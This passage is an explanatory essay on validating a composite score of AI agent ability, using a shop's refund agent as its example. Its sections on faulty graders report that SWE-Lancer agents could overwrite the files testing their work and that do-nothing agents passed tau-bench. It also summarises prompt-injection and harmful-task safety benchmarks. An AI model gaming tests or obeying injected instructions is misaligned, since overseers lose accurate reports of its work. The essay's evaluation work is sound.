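METR's time horizon has a natural unit, minutes, but Lewis doubts that equal numbers of minutes represent equal amounts of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. The upgrade was a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI if measured in minutes, but about 1.3 doublings on a logarithmic scale.

The argument is especially damaging to composites. If the engineer takes the logarithm of each sub-score before averaging, which is equivalent to using the geometric mean, B beats A. If the engineer converts the scores to log-odds instead, A wins by 1.18 to 0.70. Neither conversion changes the order of the agents on any single test. If no scale is the true one, the sub-scores alone can't show which agent has more of the combined ability. The ranking of two agents stays the same under every such conversion only when one is at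 least as good as the other on every part.

Lewis concedes that the numbers have some use. People can often tell that one gap is much larger than another, and averages of imperfect scores usually still give sensible answers about which group did better. Temperature is an encouraging precedent. The size of a degree varied between early thermometers that used different liquids, and physicists eventually settled the matter by improving their theories and instruments together. AI researchers might do the same, though so far they have few fixed points comparable to the freezing and boiling of water.

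The shop would do better to choose a unit that fits its decision than to look for the true unit of agentic ability. Lewis comes close to this view in suggesting that economic measures are the least bad. Suppose a misunderstanding that the agent fails to repair costs the shop $5 in staff time, and an unrepaired tool error costs $50. By the earlier calculation, agent A leaves each kind of mistake unrepaired in 7% of refunds and B in 12%, so mistakes cost an average of $3.85 per refund with A and $6.60 with B. A dollar saved is worth the same to the shop regardless of which sub-ability it comes from, so the shop can add these costs without further weights. A hospital or a law firm would have to work out its own costs, and might prefer a different agent.

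## How could a composite measure of agentic ability be validated?

A shop that combines its agents' sub-scores, weighting each by the cost of the corresponding kind of mistake, still has to check whether the combined score is useful. The sub-scores may omit the ability whose absence causes most bad refunds, or a free general index of model capability might have picked the same agent. The most familiar statistics don't help much with this check, because they assume that all the parts measure the same thing.

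### Why agreement among the parts isn't enough

The parts of a formative bundle need not correlate, so a low alpha doesn't count against it. But an index of tool use, chess and rhyming might also have a low alpha, so a low alpha doesn't support the bundle either. A high alpha may result solely from a shared answer format or a mixture of old and new models.

Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, objects to inferring what a construct is from how its scores behave. Kruasom argues that researchers should first define the construct, then say how each score relates to it, and only then choose their statistics. For a formative construct, the relevant evidence is whether the scores cover the whole definition, how much they overlap, how they relate to outside variables, and what changes when the researcher leaves one out.

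### Checking the list of parts

Muñoz, writing about survey questionnaires, requires expert review of a formative measure's content, because a missing part changes what the measure means. The shop could ask several employees who handle refunds to list what the job requires. It could then give them 200 records of failed refunds and have each employee assign every failure to a part on the list. Failures that fit nowhere suggest that a part is missing, and if employees classify the same failure differently, the boundary between parts may be vague. The records should come from agents, because people who know how their colleagues go wrong may not anticipate agent failures such as repeating a rejected command forty times.

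Overlap between parts causes trouble when the engineer estimates their weights from data. The usual measure is the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the variation in one sub-score that the other sub-scores predict. If every pair among five sub-scores correlates at 0.8, R² is about 0.75 and the factor is about 4. The standard error of each weight grows with the square root of the factor, so it is about twice what it would be if the sub-scores were uncorrelated.

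Muñoz avoids this problem by taking weights from experts and earlier research instead of estimating them, and the shop's cost weights have the same advantage. But if the scores for planning and for keeping track both fall whenever an agent loses its place, the composite can still count one weakness twice. It would be better for the engineer to look at which failures lower both scores and redraw the boundary between them than to delete one, since deleting it might remove something the other doesn't cover.

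### Comparing the composite with real refunds

The most important evidence is whether the composite predicts how well agents perform at the shop. Complaints are a poor measure of performance because customers who receive too much money rarely complain, so a random audit of closed cases would be better. Agents could also propose refunds for an employee to approve, which would let the shop compare weak and strong agents on the same requests without paying for their mistakes. Comparing agents would require many requests. If one agent gets 5% of 1,000 refunds wrong and another gets 7% of a different 1,000 wrong, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 4 percentage points.

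Even a composite that predicts refunds well may add little to a general index. The partial correlation measures what remains of a relationship after allowing for a third variable:

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz)r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

Suppose the composite x and the general index z each correlate at 0.6 with refund success y, and correlate with each other at 0.8. The partial correlation between the composite and refund success, controlling for the index, is 0.12 / 0.48, or 0.25. The index alone accounts for 36% of the variation in success, and the two together account for 40%. The extra 4 percentage points might be worth paying for, but the shop would have trouble detecting them. With 20 independent agents, a partial correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.25, the shop would need about 125 agents.

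### Why the formative model needs outside effects

A model with multiple indicators and multiple causes, or MIMIC model, makes outside criteria part of the measurement model. It keeps the formative equation, η = Σγᵢxᵢ + ζ, and adds one for each outcome y that agentic ability affects, such as success with refunds:

yⱼ = βⱼη + εⱼ Aalto University's *Statistical Research Methods D* (2021), a lecture course, compares the formative equation by itself to a regression that has no dependent variable.

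The model can't be estimated from the sub-scores alone. Three sub-scores have three variances and three covariances, and the model takes all six as given, which leaves nothing to determine the three weights or the variance of ζ. Adding one outcome supplies four more numbers: its own variance and its covariance with each sub-score. But even after the engineer sets β₁ to 1 to give η a unit, there are five unknowns: the three weights and the variances of ζ and ε₁. The data can't show whether unexplained success with refunds belongs to agentic ability or is peculiar to refunds. A second outcome brings the total to nine added numbers and seven unknowns, which is enough in this case. *Two Rules of Identification for Structural Equation Models* (Bollen and Davis, 2009) proves that a construct of this kind must affect at least two other variables for the model to be estimated, though meeting this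 condition doesn't guarantee that it can be.

The two spare numbers make a test possible. The effect of sub-score i on outcome j is γᵢβⱼ, so all the sub-scores must affect the outcomes in the same proportions (Franke, Preacher and Rigdon, 2008, *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators*). If agentic ability affects refunds twice as strongly as exchanges, then memory and tool use must each do so too. If memory mattered more for exchanges while tool use mattered more for refunds, a single composite could not account for the effects of both sub-scores.

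Franke and colleagues tried this with data on 331 films, treating the power of the star, the director and the producer as parts of "personnel attractiveness". When the outcomes were the numbers of cinema screens in the first two weeks, the star had the largest weight. For critics' and viewers' ratings, only the director clearly mattered. For cassette and DVD rentals, the star's effects violated the proportions that a single composite requires, and a model with all eight outcomes fitted very badly.

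The two outcomes must also differ enough to make the test worthwhile. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* illustrates the MIMIC model with job performance, using two general ratings as the outcomes, one of whether the employee performs the job well and one of whether the employee meets its requirements. Ratings this similar would show much the same proportions whatever the parts were, so the engineer should pair refunds with exchanges or warranty claims, not with a second batch of refunds.

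Edwards objects that researchers have to add outcomes even when their theory has no place for them. This matters little to a shop, which cares more about the outcomes than the construct. A more serious problem is that the weights depend on the chosen outcomes. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox discuss this as "interpretational confounding" in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*. An engineer who fixes the weights beforehand avoids this problem and can still check the proportions.

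### What a valid score would mean

People disagree about what claim the evidence from these checks should support. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of construct validity and defends the oldest, Cronbach and Meehl's.

On Borsboom's causal account, a measure of an ability is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben thinks this requirement is too strict for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute and not merely behave as if it did. Researchers who study the internal workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for reasoning. Equating the ability with the behaviour would not satisfy the causal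 account, because behaviour on one test doesn't cause behaviour on another, and only a pattern of correlations would remain.

The psychologist Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, asked whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of a score. This approach avoids the question of what exists inside the model. Freiesleben objects that it makes validity extremely broad, since even the ethical consequences of using a test become relevant, and that it offers little help in saying what reasoning is. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need more than this.

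Cronbach and Meehl proposed the nomological network, a set of stated relations among constructs and observable scores. A construct gets its meaning from these relations, which researchers then test. Borsboom objects that psychologists can rarely pin down a term this way. Freiesleben replies that psychological networks are sparse because it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas researchers can easily run dozens of tests on the same language model.

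Freiesleben's procedure has four steps: draw the network, build and check a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the benchmark results into ability scores and compare their correlations with the network, and resolve any conflicts. The last step is the hardest, because if reasoning and working memory don't correlate as expected, either a test or the theory may be wrong, and the researcher can't tell which from the correlation alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is immature. That is reasonable, but a researcher who can always blame the test never has to give up the theory, so the choice of which predictions to commit to beforehand matters a great deal.

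For the shop, Messick and Kane's account may be enough. "This agent will cost us less per refund" is a claim about one use of a score, and the shop can test it directly by auditing refunds. A network is necessary when someone calls the score "agentic ability" and expects it to apply to travel bookings as well. Freiesleben accepts that the accounts can complement one another.

A network for agentic ability would contain predictions at several levels. Scores on memory tests in different formats should correlate more with each other than with scores on tests of tool use. Giving an agent a running log should raise its score for keeping track but not its score for understanding requests. The composite should correlate with a general index, though not perfectly. Agents that do better on refunds than the index predicts should also do better than predicted on other long tasks, and their advantage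 should grow with the number of steps. Removing the employee's approval button should leave the score unchanged.

However, the network shouldn't include a prediction that agentic ability is unrelated to another ability. Freiesleben's example includes the prediction that reasoning is independent of emotional intelligence, based on research on people. Newer and larger language models are better at almost everything, so that prediction would probably fail for them even if the two abilities were distinct. A fairer test would be to predict a weaker correlation, or no correlation after adjusting for general capability.

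### Too few models, and not for long

A psychologist who needs a larger sample can usually find more people. There are only a few dozen leading language models, many of them variants of one another. If n models come in families of m, and models within a family correlate at r on each of two measures, then for judging whether the measures are related the sample is worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r²)

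independent models. With 40 models in families of five and r = 0.7, that is about 14. Adding another fine-tuned version of the same base model hardly helps.

The population also changes within months, so a composite validated on last year's agents may not suit this year's. Psychologists call the required property measurement invariance. In the version that Sühr and colleagues use, agents with the same level of an ability ξ should have the same distribution of scores X whichever group g they belong to:

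F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

The groups could be old and new models or two scaffolds. If one scaffold automatically summarises the conversation, two agents that keep track equally well may get different scores on a test that requires quoting earlier messages. The test would then be measuring something about the scaffold as well as the ability.

Companies can train a model on a benchmark's questions, or on thousands like them, a problem that human testing has only in a milder form. If they do this for tool use but not for recovery from error, the tool-use score may rise without the model doing much better in the shop, and the score's old weight in the composite becomes misleading. The best protection is to test the model on requests that arrive after its release, since no company can have trained it on them.

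### Faulty tasks and graders

A sub-score can also be wrong because the test is broken. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two requirements. Task validity means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means the grader passes an attempt if and only if the attempt succeeded. They assessed ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven, and reporting in all ten.

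| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes every impossible request | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | 100% possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unchecked language model as judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
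| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

These figures describe the benchmarks in 2025, but the τ-bench fault could easily recur in a refund test. A good test must include customers who aren't entitled to a refund. If they make up 38% of the requests and the grader only checks that no money moved, an agent that never replies will score 38%. Such an agent did score 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. For these requests, the shop's grader should also check that the agent looked up the order and explained the refusal.

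Zhu, Jin and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist and used it to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. One of its graders searched the database log for a certain command without checking that it had run. Correcting this and other faults removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to a newer benchmark, in which a separate agent computes every score on data hidden from the agent under test. Such precautions are worth the effort because a composite could otherwise include a score that an agent can earn by doing nothing.

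### The same agent on another day

Even with a sound grader, an agent's result on a task may change from one run to the next. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agents five times on each of 50 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, results varied between pass, partial credit and fail on 18% to 46% of the tasks. These percentages are also unstable. Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 46%, but it was 25% in an earlier round that used the 87 tasks from which the 50 came.

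They also checked recorded passes in four ways: whether the benchmark's own grader gives the same result when rerun, whether the agent's answer can be traced to work it did, whether its report of success is true, and whether the result is stable over five runs. Only 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 did, and instability was the most common reason for failure. Requiring all four is strict, and a pass also fails if nobody can rerun the grader, but excluding the passes that couldn't be regraded raises the first figure only to 25.7%.

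An average success rate does not show this instability. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 80% of refund types and always fails on the rest, while another has an 80% chance of success on each attempt, whatever the type. Both average 80%, but the first succeeds five times in a row on 80% of the types and the second on about 33% (0.8⁵). *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) examined 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found that success rates differed by up to 24.9 percentage points depending on whether a task counted as solved when any run succeeded or only when all did.

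A composite can look more reliable than the results it combines. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, reports that one agent's overall index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100 across five runs. Yet in 16 of the 32 test scenarios, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. These changes largely cancelled out in the total, but they would not in a sub-score based on three or four scenarios.

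Noise also weakens the observed correlations between sub-scores. A sub-score's reliability is the share of its variation across agents that isn't noise. The observed correlation between two sub-scores is their true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.6, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.48, which an engineer might mistake for evidence that the abilities are distinct. If all the noise comes from variation between runs, averaging five runs raises each reliability to 0.88 and the observed correlation to 0.71.

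The engineer should also find out why the runs differ. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) considers randomness in the model or environment, ambiguous instructions, and changes in the agent's plan as possible causes. An ambiguous refund request is a fault in the test, but an agent that changes its plan from run to run may have a weakness that the composite should measure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separately measures consistency in outcomes, in the steps agents take, and in cost.

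### Four tests of "agent safety"

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined whether benchmarks that share a label can replace one another. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers. In R-Judge, a model decides whether a recorded run was unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparison covers the other three benchmarks and the 18 models that completed all three.

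The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless runs as harmless. Wang and colleagues had expected the benchmarks to disagree because they test different behaviour, and the team doesn't conclude that any of them is invalid. A formative measure of safety could include all three. But a developer who chooses a model by one benchmark and calls it the safest is treating that benchmark as a substitute for the others, which the data don't support.

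The 0.22 is not adjusted for capability. Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability when they compared the safety scores with outside measures. They ranked the models on a safety score, on the outside measure and on capability, taken as the average of standardised MMLU and GPQA scores. They then removed from the first two rankings whatever the capability ranking predicted, and correlated what remained.

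Capability correlated at 0.60 with success on the retail tasks of τ²-bench. After adjusting for capability, no safety score had a clear relationship with that success, but AgentHarm still correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests disguised to get past their safeguards. This is convergent evidence, since both tests concern compliance with harmful requests. The adjustment covers only what MMLU and GPQA measure, so differences in tool use or planning may remain. These differences can affect AgentHarm scores because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and Llama 3.1 8B may have scored high partly because it could not complete the tasks.

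The sample was too small to answer most of these questions. With 18 independent models, a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The comparison with τ²-bench could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. With seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Removing one developer's models could change the 0.02 figure to −0.22 or 0.39, depending on the developer.

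The audit also found a scoring fault much like the one in τ-bench. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe runs a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7% of the runs are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

### A protocol for the refund agent

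The engineer could begin by defining the composite as the expected cost of an agent's mistakes per refund, with five parts: understanding the request, applying the policy, using tools, keeping track and recovering from errors. Each part needs a written rule for which mistakes belong to it. Keeping track, for example, might cover any mistake that would have been the right action if the agent had correctly remembered what it had already done. The engineer should set the cost of each kind of mistake before seeing any results.

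Next, the engineer runs six models from six developers in the same four scaffolds, which makes 24 agents. One scaffold might be plain, one might add a running log, one might force a check before each payment, and one might have both the log and the check. Each part gets two tests of 50 tasks in different formats, and every agent attempts every task five times, for 60,000 short runs in all. Six models are too few to conclude much about models in general. But comparing the same model with and without the log is an experiment, so it can show what the log changes even in a small sample.

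The engineer then writes down and dates the predictions, along with the results that would count against them. The thresholds below are only examples.

| Prediction | Result that counts against it | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests of one part agree more than tests of different parts | Tests in the same format agree more than tests of the same part | The tests |
| The log raises the score for keeping track by at least 10 points and the others by less than 3 | All five scores rise together | The division into parts |
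| Employees can assign at least 90% of real failures to one of the parts | More than 10% fit nowhere | The list, by adding a part |
| Leaving out any part makes the predicted costs less accurate | Accuracy stays the same without one of them | That part's test or its place in the list |
| The composite predicts real costs better than a general index does | The index does as well or better | The use of the composite to choose agents |
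| The parts affect refunds and exchanges in the same proportions | Memory matters mainly for exchanges | The name, which should then refer only to refunds |

The held-out test could use 1,000 real requests that reached the shop after all six models were released. Two employees decide the correct outcome of each request, and every agent handles all of them in a copy of the shop's system. The test also includes an agent that does nothing, to check whether the grading is too lenient. The agents will ask questions that the original customers never answered, so the copy needs simulated customers, who may be more patient than real ones. The shop should therefore repeat the comparison on a smaller number of live refunds, with an employee approving each one.

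The index gives each model one number, so it can't predict any difference between scaffolds, and outperforming it would be too easy a test for the composite. A fairer comparison would add a fixed adjustment for each scaffold to the index. When predicting each model's costs, the engineer would estimate these adjustments from the other five models. If this simpler method predicts costs as well as the composite does, the shop should use it to choose an agent and keep the sub-scores for finding what to repair.

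When a new model comes out, the engineer can run it in the four scaffolds and predict its costs before it handles any new requests. If the error is much larger than for the first six models, the old results no longer justify using the composite for new models, and the engineer has to find out whether the tests, the weights or the list of parts is out of date.
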